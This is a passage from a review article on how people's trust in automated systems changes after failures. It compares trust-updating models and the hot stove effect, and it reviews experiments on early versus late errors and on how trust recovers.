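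The Beta model is the balanced case with unequal steps. Its learning rate is the size of the new step divided by all the experience collected so far, including that step. In the example, the rate on the first task is 1/6 for a success and 3/8 for a failure. Both rates then fall just fast enough to offset the dilution.

Under the falling-rate rule, the user who meets the failure first still has a trust level of only 0.64 after nine successes, because the user had largely stopped learning when those successes came. The late failure lowers trust by less than 3 points. The rule could describe someone who forms an opinion of a system in the first few days and then pays little attention to how it performs. It is hard to defend as a way of estimating reliability, since a stable system's first task is no better a guide to its reliability than its tenth.

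Evidence that trust changes quickly at first and slowly later therefore does not by itself show that early failures do lasting damage. Showing that requires measuring how fast these changes shrink, or comparing final trust after the same events in different orders.

### Adding a stopping rule

Under all three rules, the user gives the system every task, whatever has happened before, but many users are free to stop using it. Suppose the user with fixed-rate updating stops once trust falls below 0.60.

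After the early failure, trust is 0.56, so the user stops using the system. Trust stays there because the nine successes that would have followed never happen. After the late failure, trust is 0.65, and the user continues. If the system keeps succeeding, trust passes 0.80 again after six more tasks and reaches 0.88 after ten.

With the stopping rule, the early failure does more harm than the later one, even though the rule for updating trust still gives more weight to recent events. Without the stopping rule, the user with the early failure ended 18 points higher than the other user. With it, the same user is 9 points lower after ten tasks and 32 points lower after twenty.

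A failure on any of the first four tasks takes this user's trust below 0.60. From the fifth task on, trust is high enough that one failure no longer does so. If each task had a 10 per cent chance of failing, about 34 per cent of such users would give up on the system within four tasks, and a survey of current users would miss them.

The early user's opinion of the system is also mistaken, and nothing will correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after someone who burns a hand on a stove and then avoids it even when it is cold. They studied how organisations and individuals learn, not trust in automation. Both tend to repeat what has worked, which biases them against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against new and risky options, so an apparent dislike of change may be only the result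 of learning from experience.

This mechanism preserves only underestimates, because a user who overestimates a system keeps using it and finds out about its failures, while a user who underestimates it stops and learns nothing more. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that a bias remains even if people use the option less rather than abandon it. In the ten-task example, if the user with the early failure then gave the system only one task in three, they would have seen three successes instead of nine after nine more tasks, and their trust would be 0.68 instead of 0.83.

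Slower learning weakens the effect, as Denrell and March point out. If a failure removed only 20 per cent of trust, the first one would leave the user's trust at 0.64, and use would continue. Imprecise learning and unreliable memory also weaken the effect, but all three make people more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

The stopping rule in the example is too strict to describe most people. Under fixed-rate updating, two failures in a row bring trust from any level to 0.49 or lower, so every user of an imperfect system would eventually stop for good, and early failures would only make this happen sooner. The Beta model's prediction is more realistic, because a user with a long record of successes can see several failures and stay above the threshold. A failure on the first task still ends use, since it lowers trust to 0.50, while a failure on the tenth leaves trust at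 0.76. The stopping rule therefore makes early failures worse even in the Beta model, which otherwise ignores the order of failures.

### When the hot stove effect fails

The effect depends on the user learning nothing more about the system after they stop using it. If they learn about it another way, or cannot stop using it, the early failure may do no lasting harm.

Some users have to keep using the automation after it fails, like the clerk who reads no Portuguese and needs the translation program for letters. In the example, one more success would take the user with the early failure from 0.56 to just over 0.60, and that user would no longer have a reason to stop. Participants in most laboratory experiments also keep seeing the aid's advice, so these experiments can show primacy or recency in the ratings but not the hot stove effect.

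Other users can watch a system even when they are not relying on it. Lee and See noted this about automation that gathers information, and Gao and Lee model such automation separately from automation that operators can judge only while using it, such as a photocopier's sorting function.

Their model also has a more realistic stopping rule, based on the difference between trust in the automation and the operator's confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Operators switch to manual control when trust falls far enough below self-confidence, and switch back only when it rises far enough above. Gao and Lee set the required difference at 0.27, so an operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.60 leaves the automation when trust drops below 0.33 and returns only when it exceeds 0.87. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode.

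Gao and Lee simulated automation that developed faults and later recovered. The simulated operators abandoned it at the same rate whether or not they could watch it. After it recovered, those who could still see its performance went back to it sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference might explain why trust and reliance recovered quickly in some experiments, while trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments differed in other ways and the effect of seeing the automation's performance comes from a simulation.

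In Gao and Lee's model, when operators have no information about the automation, their belief about it drifts back towards its initial level. Adding this drift to the ten-task example would bring some users back to the automation. If trust closed 10 per cent of its gap to 0.80 during each task the user did alone, it would pass 0.60 after two tasks. The drift would not bring back a user who started with a poor opinion of the system.

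*TIP (2023)*, a model of trust in teams of people and robots, extends the Beta model to second-hand experience. When people hear how much a teammate trusts a robot, they compare that with their own trust and revise their own. In the Beta model, a user who stopped using a system when their trust was 0.50 has *a* = 4 and *b* = 4. If a colleague's praise counted for as much as two successes, the user's trust would rise to 6/10, enough to try the system again. TIP assumes that teammates cooperate and report their trust truthfully.

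Colleagues can also pass on distrust. Someone whose own experience with a system has been good may stop using it after hearing that it failed for someone else, so an early failure can affect more people than the user who experienced it.

### Convergent and contingent trust

In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) offer a general way to describe these differences. Trust is convergent if it moves towards similar endpoints wherever it starts, and contingent if small early differences lead to different endpoints. They note that research usually assumes trust within a team converges, but most studies last only hours or days, much less than the missions they are interested in, such as deep space exploration.

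Without a stopping rule, early failures have no permanent effect on trust under either the Beta model or fixed-rate updating. If a system is 90 per cent reliable, the steps in the example bring trust to 0.75 in the long run under the Beta model and make it fluctuate around an average of 0.75 under fixed-rate updating. Because both rules predict the same average level after long use, measuring that level cannot show which rule people follow.

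The falling-rate rule converges too slowly for the convergence to matter much in practice. After ten tasks, trust differs by 19 points between the user who saw an early failure and the user who saw a late one. If the system succeeded on each of the next 990 tasks, the gap would still be about 12 points.

If users stop using a system when their trust falls too low, a small difference in when a failure occurs can have a lasting effect on trust. Under fixed-rate updating, a user whose only failure comes on the fourth task falls to a trust level of 0.598 and stops. A user whose only failure comes on the fifth falls to 0.608 and continues. The first user's trust stays at 0.598, while the second comes to trust the system almost completely if the successes continue.

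Renata and Lee found contingent behaviour in a simulation of teams. Their simulated team members' levels of trust did not converge over time, even though they used the automation, took turns and talked to one another. Renata and Lee report that this divergence is consistent with data from human subjects. That only weakly supports their particular mechanism, since individual stopping rules, or differences in how strongly people react to failures, could also make trust diverge. To reduce the divergence, they suggest structured debriefs and displays that give the whole team the same feedback about the automation.

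### How well the models fit

Guo and Yang compared the Beta model with two others using ratings from 39 people, each of whom completed 100 trials with simulated drones. To predict one person's trust, they first estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these values to fit the person's own ratings on the first ten trials and on every tenth trial after that.

The Beta model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a model by Xu and Dudek that treats trust as a hidden quantity. The comparison was not quite even, because Guo and Yang adapted the other two models to use only the drones' record of successes and failures. Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they intervene.

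Guo and Yang attribute the advantage partly to stabilisation. Most participants' ratings moved more at the start than later. The two competing models use fixed rates, so they cannot reproduce this pattern, and they sometimes predict values outside the scale. The result is evidence against a constant learning rate, at least in a session of about an hour with a system that does not change. It does not show whether the rate falls as 1/t or faster, so it leaves open whether order matters.

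The regular corrections also make the task easier. The Beta model's error was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. A model that is corrected often can be accurate even if it is wrong about how long the effect of an early failure lasts.

Other models have been tested mainly on reliance. In his thesis, Lee used a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance among 24 people who ran a similar plant, depending on the order of the faults and on whether the operators heard informative sounds. Gao and Lee chose some of the parameter values to fit the same data, so their model would probably account for less of the variance in new data.

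In the condition where the model accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, they also tested a version that set trust equal to the operator's latest belief about the automation, with no weight on earlier trust. That version still accounted for 77 per cent. Two different assumptions about how long past trust matters therefore explained the operators' behaviour almost equally well.

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* suggests that recency may have affected how people weighed automated searchers' ability and search strategy. In the experiment, 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside automated searchers that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the ones they found. The searcher's ability changed within each block of 21 trials for one group and stayed the same throughout each block for the other. A model that took account of the sequence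 of trials worked better for the group with frequent changes and moderately improved predictions of the next rating. The experiment did not compare early failures with late ones.

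## Experiments that compare early and late failures

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether an early or a late failure does more harm. In some, an early failure reduced reliance or trust for longer, while in others people trusted a system least if it failed at the end. Much of the conflict seems to come from when the researchers measured trust. By the end of a session, a user who saw an early failure has usually seen many successes since, unlike a user who saw the system fail on the last task.

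### Experiments in which early failures did more harm

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments with people who used an algorithm's predictions to make decisions. The algorithm made a substantial error either when participants had just started using it or after they had used it for a long time. The early error reduced reliance considerably, and reliance stayed low, whereas the late error caused a smaller, temporary drop. But when participants had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

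*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) also found that an early error reduced reliance more than a late one, but the effect did not last. In the experiment, 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a record of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

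The two studies therefore agree that an early error affects reliance more than a late one, but not on how long the effect lasts. The second study's reliance result is less certain than it looks, because a significant fall after one error and a non-significant fall after another do not show that the two falls differ. The non-significant fall may have narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

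Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022), in *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, studied trust in a self-driving car. Sixty-one drivers sat in a simulator for 35 minutes while the automation drove along a motorway. At one point the lane markings disappeared for 350 metres, and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres until it detected them again. About half of the drivers experienced this one minute into the drive, and the rest near the end. In between, the car correctly handled roadworks, a slow truck and a deer. Every drive ended with an unplanned request for the driver to take over.

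Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at ten points during the drive. According to the researchers' statistical model, trust was about 26 points lower at the late failure than during uneventful driving, and about 17 points lower at the early one. The immediate drop may have been larger at the late failure because trust had had more time to rise. Drivers who saw the early failure regained some trust by the next rating, six minutes later, but then gained no more, even though the car handled the next situations correctly. Trust in the late-failure group rose during the same period.

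The other group had not yet experienced their failure, so this shows only that an early failure had a lasting effect compared with no failure, not that it does more lasting harm than a late one. Among drivers whose warning lights always matched the situation, those with the late failure gave trust ratings 7.65 points higher on average than those with the early failure. But more of the ten ratings came after the early failure, so it would lower the average more even if both failures reduced trust equally. The researchers did not find this difference among drivers who also experienced false alerts and missed warnings.

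A questionnaire after the drive allows a better comparison. Manchon and colleagues divided the drivers into four pairs of groups, by their initial trust and by whether the warning lights were consistent. In three pairs, the median final score was higher after the late failure, by 5, 10 and 14 points, and in the fourth it was 1 point lower. With only seven to nine drivers in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, most of them are the opposite of what a recency effect would produce, since drivers in the late groups had two bad experiences shortly before the questionnaire.

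### Experiments in which late failures did more harm

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed people the same six videos in different orders. In each video, a robot arm tried to pick up furniture parts and deliver them to a bin. It succeeded in two videos, delivered only some of the parts in two, and failed completely in two. The researchers analysed the answers of 53 people, who saw the failures first, in the middle or last.

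After each video, participants rated how competently the robot had done the task. At the end, they played a short memory game, so that they would have to answer from memory, and then rated the robot as a whole. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Position of the two failures | Final trust | Final competence | Average of the ratings after each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.68 | 2.93 | 3.46 |
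| Middle | 3.65 | 2.88 | 3.73 |
| Last | 2.59 | 2.01 | 3.61 |

Final trust and final competence were both significantly lower when the failures came last than in either of the other orders. The averages in the last column did not differ significantly, so the groups seem to have judged the individual videos in much the same way and differed only when they judged the robot as a whole.

Luebbers and colleagues call this a recency bias, but lower trust may be a reasonable response to a robot that seems to be getting worse. Someone who sees two successes, then two partial successes, then two failures might reasonably expect another failure. This explains the competence ratings less well, because several of the competence questions were about what the robot had already done, which was the same for everyone. The last videos probably affected how people remembered the robot's record as well as what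 they expected next.

In a 2023 experiment, Wang, Lu and colleagues tested a system that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Depending on the condition, the system made several errors in a row early, midway or late in the task, or never made consecutive errors. Its average reliability was the same in every condition. People trusted it significantly less when the consecutive errors came late than when it made none in a row.

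Wang and colleagues attribute this to the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Their result fits the rule, but they compared a late run of errors with no run, so the result does not show that late errors do more harm than early ones. People may also take several errors in a row at the end as a sign that the system has broken down.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the timing and severity of an error. They had 364 people check an image classifier's work, some as military operators and others as social media moderators protecting children. Participants saw 14 images, said whether they agreed with each classification, and then learned the right answer. The classifier made one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless,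 except in the control groups, where it made none.

The mistake came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between. The researchers used 117 other people's judgments of seriousness to choose severe and minor mistakes. Participants rated their trust in the classifier only once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Mistake | On the first image | At a random point | On the last image | No mistake |
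|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake made almost no difference to trust, whenever it occurred. Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image, but only 0.26 points lower than after a severe mistake on the first. Freel and colleagues list significant differences between individual groups only in the military setting. Those differences are between a severe mistake at the end and either minor mistakes or no mistake. None is between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning.

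Neither control group saw a mistake, yet the "severe" control group's average rating was 0.14 points higher than the "minor" one's, which shows how much ratings can vary by chance. When the researchers left out both control groups, timing still had a significant effect overall, but only just (p = .047). The evidence that timing matters more for severe mistakes was weaker (p = .08).

Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which Rossi and colleagues (2017) found that severe errors by a robot affected trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end. Severity may therefore determine whether timing matters, but it does not explain whether early or late failures do more harm.

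In *When the AI is wrong* (Mesters, 2025), participants in a simulated chemical plant estimated what percentage of an image was orange, received an estimate from an AI assistant, and could then change their own. The assistant's advice was wrong on 10 per cent of trials. Among the 197 people in the analysis, those whose assistant erred early rated it as significantly more trustworthy than those whose assistant erred late, the opposite of what Mesters expected. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they relied on its advice.

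### Time to recover

Most of these final ratings do not isolate the effect of timing. In the image experiment by Freel and colleagues, people who saw the mistake on the first image saw 13 correct classifications before they rated their trust, while people who saw it on the last image saw none between the mistake and the rating. Lower trust in the second group could mean that a late failure does more damage, or only that trust has not had time to recover.

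Some participants' comments support the second explanation. One wrote that the classifier had seemed bad because it got the first image wrong, but surprisingly good once it classified the rest correctly. Comments like this were common among social media moderators who saw a severe mistake at the start. People in the military setting who saw a severe mistake at the start remained more cautious.

Results from the middle group in the experiment by Luebbers and colleagues also suggest that trust can recover quickly. These participants saw one partial and one full success after the failures, while the group that saw the failures first saw two of each afterward. Final trust was almost the same in both groups, so two better performances may have been enough to restore most of the trust that participants would have lost after a failure at the end.

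This is faster than gradual updating would predict. If each video had moved trust a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and a partial success had counted as half a success, the middle group's final trust would have been about halfway between the other two groups'. It was almost the same as in the group that saw the failures first, so the last video or two may have largely determined the rating. However, with about 18 people in each group, the experiment cannot measure such a pattern precisely.

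One solution is to let the late group continue until it has seen as many successes after the failure as the early group did. In the ten-task example, the user with fixed-rate updating ended with trust of 0.83 after an early failure and 0.65 after a late one. Nine more successes would raise trust after the late failure to 0.86, slightly above the 0.83 for the early one. The late failure would then seem to have done less harm, although neither the user nor the failure has changed.

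This comparison is not entirely fair either, because the user with the late failure has now seen 18 successes and the other user only nine. A session with one failure consists of the successes before it, the failure itself and the successes after it. An experiment that moves the failure changes the number of successes before it, so it must also change either the number after it or the length of the session.

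### Running trust and final ratings

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, asked people to operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in different runs. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, and how often and when they switched out of the autonomous mode. According to Luebbers and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to take control when reliability dropped in the middle of a run or later than when it dropped at the beginning, but the evidence for this difference was not statistically strong.

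In a second experiment, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues compared trust ratings made during a run with the usual questionnaire afterwards (*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, 2013). According to Luebbers and colleagues, trust fell steeply when the robot became unreliable and rose slowly once it performed well again. The questionnaire did not show the trust that people had lost because of an early drop in reliability.

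The 2013 experiment therefore suggests that people may lose a lot of trust early on but show little sign of it later. It does not show that early failures do more harm to final trust. The temporary loss still matters, because an operator who distrusts a robot for only the first half of a mission may do work by hand that the robot could have done.

Luebbers and colleagues recommend asking for ratings throughout an experiment and averaging them, to reduce the effect of the last event. This worked for their videos because participants based each rating only on the video they had just seen, so the order hardly affected the average. Averaging would not work for ratings of running trust, because an early failure lowers the average more than a late one does.

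Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that early events would affect judgments more than late ones (primacy) when people judge a short, simple task once, after it is over. Freel and colleagues' participants judged in this way but, contrary to the prediction, a severe mistake at the end of the task lowered trust at least as much as one at the beginning.

Research on judgments of people and services is also mixed. Luebbers and colleagues describe a study in which Smith and colleagues showed people a video of an ultimate frisbee player performing skills from best to worst or from worst to best. Viewers gave more weight to what they had seen first when they judged the player's ability only at the end, but the researchers found no such effect when viewers judged after each skill. In Garnefeld and Steinhoff's study of hypothetical hotel stays, bad experiences affected satisfaction more when they came late,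 but good ones affected it more when they came early. If the hotel result also holds for automation, a good start and a good end would both help, and a failure would do the most harm near the end.

### Reliance and ratings

Among the experiments in the table, those that found early failures more harmful were more likely to measure reliance, while those that found late failures more harmful mostly used final ratings.

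| Experiment | Reliance | Trust during use | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Early failure worse, unless users had more control | | |
| Kahr and colleagues | Fell significantly only after early failure | Fell after both and recovered | |
| Mesters | No significant difference | | Late failure worse |
| Manchon and colleagues | | Larger drop after late failure | Early failure slightly worse in three of four comparisons |
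| Luebbers and colleagues | | | Late failure worse |
| Freel and colleagues | | | Late failure slightly worse if severe |

The pattern could arise because reliance and trust differ, or because they are measured at different times. Researchers usually measure reliance on each task during the session, but often ask about trust only after the session ends. To separate the two explanations, they need to measure reliance and trust in the same people, as Kahr and colleagues and Mesters did.

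In both of those experiments, late errors affected ratings more clearly than reliance, even within the same session. Kahr and colleagues found that trust fell after a late error, while reliance did not fall significantly. In Mesters's experiment, people who saw the error late gave the assistant lower ratings but relied on its advice about as much as the others.

Late in a session, users may have settled into a way of working with the system and continue it even after their opinion of the system has changed. A change in reliance may also be harder to detect after a late error because few tasks remain. If an error occurs on the twelfth of 14 cases, researchers have only two cases left in which to measure whether people follow the advice less often.

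Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors, which would explain why reliance did not differ. People cannot easily tell by eye whether an image is 38 or 48 per cent orange. But some participants must have noticed something, because the timing of the error affected their ratings.

### Watching, acting and being free to stop

The results may also differ because some participants used the system while others only watched it. Luebbers and colleagues' participants only watched videos, and they trusted the robot least after late failures. Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Kahr and colleagues made decisions with an algorithm's help, and early errors affected them more than late ones. Someone who has to decide whether to follow advice may form an opinion of the system sooner than someone who only watches.

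The other experiments do not fit this explanation. The drivers in Manchon and colleagues' experiment had little to do while the car drove itself, but the early failure had a lasting effect on their trust. The participants in Mesters's experiment made their own estimates on every trial, but rated the assistant lower after a late error. Watching a system may well affect people differently from using it, but that alone does not explain the conflicting results.

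Kim and colleagues' result on control is more helpful. It may be that users with little control must either accept or reject a prediction, so a small loss of trust can turn acceptance into rejection, while users with more control can give the prediction slightly less weight. Suppose an early error lowers a user's trust from 0.62 to 0.58. A user who accepts predictions only when trust is above 0.60 would go from accepting all of them to accepting none. If the user instead weights each prediction by trust, the weight falls by only 0.04.

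The experiments by Mesters and by Kahr and colleagues partly support this interpretation. Participants in both could revise their own judgments after receiving advice. Mesters found no effect of timing on reliance, and Kahr and colleagues found only a temporary one. But neither experiment varied how much control participants had, so differences in the tasks or errors could also explain why the results differ from Kim and colleagues' first result.

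Every participant in the experiments by Luebbers and colleagues and by Freel and colleagues saw every result. The experiments therefore could not produce the hot stove effect, in which users stop using a system and so never see its later successes. Outside the laboratory, some people who saw the classifier mislabel the first image would have stopped using it. The final ratings therefore probably underestimate the harm that early failures do when users are free to stop.

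The lasting fall in reliance after an early error in Kim and colleagues' experiments has two possible explanations. If participants who rejected the algorithm's predictions still learned how accurate they were, they must have given the later successes little weight. If they did not learn this, the hot stove effect could explain the result, even for participants who were willing to change their minds. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary whether people see the results of predictions they reject.

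### A fairer test

A better experiment would allow equal time for trust to recover after early and late failures, and would include a group that sees no failure. Suppose participants complete 43 tasks without knowing how many there will be. The system fails on task 3 for one group, on task 23 for another, and never for a third. Both failures involve the same task, and participants learn the correct result straight away, so the two failures are equally serious and noticeable.

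The experiment should measure three effects separately:

- **The immediate drop.** Participants rate their trust before and after the failure. The researchers subtract the change in the group without a failure over the same task.
- **Trust after an equal number of later successes.** Each group has seen 20 successes after its failure by task 23 or task 43. At that point, the researchers compare its trust with that of the group without a failure after the same number of tasks.
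- **Total reliance over the session.** Participants choose on each task whether to use the system or do the work themselves, and the researchers count how often they use it.

Trust may keep rising as people gain experience. Without a comparison to the group that saw no failure, the group whose automation fails on task 23 could seem to recover better simply because it has seen more successes by the second measurement. The comparison shows how much each failure lowered trust, although the two failure groups still differ in experience.

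The three updating rules predict different results for the first two measures. The table extends the ten-task example so that nine successes follow the failure, whether it occurs on task 1 or task 10. The lasting loss is the difference in trust between this user and one who has completed the same number of tasks without a failure. All figures are points out of 100.

| Rule | Immediate drop, early failure | Immediate drop, late failure | Lasting loss, early failure | Lasting loss, late failure |
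|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 24 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Beta model | 30 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| Falling rate | 24 | 3 | 21 | 3 |

Under fixed-rate updating, timing makes little difference once both users have had time to recover, although a final rating after ten tasks would strongly suggest that late failures are worse. Under the Beta model, the early failure does more harm on both measures, even though trust after a given set of results does not depend on their order. Whether early failures "hurt more" can therefore depend on the definition, even when researchers know exactly how trust changes, so they should choose the definition before collecting data.

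None of these rules fully describes what Manchon and colleagues found. The larger immediate drop after the late failure fits only fixed-rate updating. But under that rule, the drivers who experienced the early failure should have kept regaining trust as the car handled later situations correctly, and they did not.

Measuring total reliance requires two versions of the experiment. In one, participants see how the system would have done on every task, including those they do themselves. In the other, they see its results only when they use it. If an early failure reduces reliance more in the second version, the hot stove effect is probably responsible. Researchers can compare trust after the same 20 later successes only in the first version, because participants who stop using the system in the second will not see those successes.

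Comparing total reliance also favours the late group, because a failure on task 3 can affect the next 40 decisions, while one on task 23 can affect only the next 20. This difference matters in practice if the system is new and people will use it for a fixed period, but in a laboratory the researcher decides how long that period is. Researchers should therefore also report reliance over the 20 tasks after each failure.

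Asking people to rate their trust during the session may change how they combine successes and failures, so some participants should rate it only once, at the end. The others should rate it at the same points in every group, because a question that appeared only after a failure could draw attention to that failure.

The experiment would also need more people than most of these studies had. Freel and colleagues' ratings of severe mistakes had a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, and the averages for early and late mistakes differed by 0.26. By a standard approximation, the experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Freel and colleagues had about 45 for each combination of severity and timing, and Luebbers and colleagues had about 18 for each order of videos.

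## How far trust returns after a failure

After a single failure, trust often returns within a few tasks if the user can see the system succeed. In one experiment, two successes more than made up for a failure. But in another, trust kept falling for 300 trials while the system improved from no better than a coin toss to perfect.

Trust recovery is the rise in trust that comes from a system's successes after a failure, whereas trust repair is an act meant to restore trust, such as an apology or an explanation. Repair can raise trust before the system succeeds again.

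### Three meanings of "slow"

Someone who says that trust recovers slowly may mean that:

- it takes more than one success to make up for one failure;
- it takes many tasks;
- it takes a long time, measured in days or months.

The number of successes needed to make up for a failure depends on how much more a failure changes trust than a success does. About three were needed in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment and about 20 in Manzey and colleagues' experiment with a simulated space capsule.

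Recovery also takes more tasks the more often the system fails while trust is recovering. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust rose by an average of 1.6 points after a success and fell by an average of 4.3 after a failure. At those rates, trust in an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time would rise by about 1 point per task, so recovery would take four or five tasks instead of three. If the aid were right 75 per cent of the time, trust would rise by only an eighth of a point per task, and recovery would take about 34 tasks.

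How long recovery takes depends on how often the user uses the system. Three successes might take ten minutes for someone who checks alarms all day, but nine months for an accountant who uses a program once a quarter.

Most experiments last a single session, so they reveal little about recovery over weeks or months. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe two longer studies. In one, people came to trust a robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. In the other, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more, despite its mistakes, as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. Both results concern how trust grows gradually, not how it recovers from a particular failure.

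### Recovery after one failure

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. After the last video, they answered the same questions with no money at stake.

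The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). They call this score perceived reliability, which is close in meaning to trust.

The groups differed only in the first video, which showed a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or just a success. Everyone then saw two successes. The table gives the average change in the score after the first video.

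| What the robot did first | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Among people who saw the robot succeed without a failure, the score rose by 1.31. The mistake with the flask may not have reduced trust because 42 per cent of the people who saw it thought the robot had done its task. The differences between the five types of failure narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

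The data from Violette and colleagues are not precise enough to establish their conclusion that a success straight after a failure has the same effect as a success without one. The score rose 1.08 points less when the robot first pushed the bottle than when it succeeded at once. With only about 30 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 3 points, or slightly in the other direction.

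The evidence that later successes restore trust is stronger. After the last two videos, the average score in every group was higher than before the first video, and 95 per cent of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. The people who had seen only the robot pushing the bottle had lost 3.40 points, so two successes must have raised their score by more than that. On average, then, two successes were enough to make up for a failure.

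Participants whose first video showed only a failure still ended with a lower average score than the others, 3.88 compared with 4.58. This could be a lasting effect of the failure, but these participants had also seen one fewer success, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Kraus and colleagues also found fast recovery, using trust questionnaires instead of bets. In their first study, 31 people in a driving simulator rated their trust in an automated car from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres on a motorway. For about half of them, the automation malfunctioned before the fourth rating and brought the car to a safe stop at the side of the road. These drivers' trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. At the seventh rating it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 among drivers who had no malfunction.

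A second study, with 47 people, produced a similar result. Among drivers who had received no explanation of malfunctions, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, but two ratings later it was higher than before the fall. The groups in these studies had only 11 to 16 drivers each, so Kraus and colleagues could have missed a modest, lasting loss of trust.

By contrast, drivers in Manchon and colleagues' simulator regained only some of their trust after the car zigzagged. One possible reason for the difference is that Kraus and colleagues' car signalled that something was wrong and stopped safely, which may have reassured drivers that it could handle its own malfunctions.

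### Falling trust in an improving system

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) studied an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. Participants played geologists who classified soil samples by colour. On each trial, the aid recommended blue or orange, and then an image of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds. The colours were split 51 to 49, and participants had to say which was more common. They never learned whether they or the aid had been right.

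For 53 people, the aid began at 50 per cent reliability, no better than chance, and improved by 10 percentage points every 50 trials until it was always right. For another 45, it got worse in the same steps. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between locations, but not in which direction. They rated their trust every ten trials on a scale from 0 to 100.

Trust fell in both groups. Among people whose aid was improving, trust fell steadily and did not rise even during the last 50 trials, when the aid made no mistakes. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time at first and became perfect after 150 trials. Their trust grew over the first 200 trials and then levelled off.

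Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people who started with the 50 per cent aid may have lost so much trust that they could not regain it, or may have started to disregard its advice. They also consider whether participants failed to notice the improvement. According to a post about the research on a Dalhousie University blog, people who receive bad advice at the start stop checking the aid, and without feedback they never find out that it has improved.

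Trust grew among people with the 70 per cent aid, although in the first 50 trials they had trusted their aid less than people with the 50 per cent aid trusted theirs. This is evidence against the idea that trust had fallen too low to recover.

Participants do not seem to have ignored the advice completely either, since accuracy rose in the group whose aid improved and fell in the group whose aid got worse. But people can follow advice without learning how good it is. A participant who couldn't tell which colour was more common might have accepted the recommendation without any way of knowing afterwards whether it was correct.

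Without feedback, participants could judge the aid only by comparing its advice with their own impression of the image, which probably made the improvement harder to see. Someone who would be right 75 per cent of the time without help would agree with an aid that guesses at random on 50 per cent of trials and with a perfect aid on 75 per cent, so the perfect aid would seem wrong on one trial in four. For someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, agreement would rise only from 50 to 60 per cent.

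This may be why trust followed reliability more closely when participants were more confident in their own ability. But it cannot fully explain the result, because even a small rise in agreement should have raised trust a little. Trust grew only among the people who started with the 70 per cent aid, although they had no feedback either. In the example, the first person's agreement with that aid would rise by 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for the aid that started at 50 per cent.

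The blog post's explanation fits these results better. People who stop checking an aid will not notice that it has improved, even if they sometimes follow its advice, which resembles the hot stove effect. This failure to notice would explain why trust did not rise, but not why it kept falling. The post also says that people often come to distrust automation over long periods of use, which might explain the decline.

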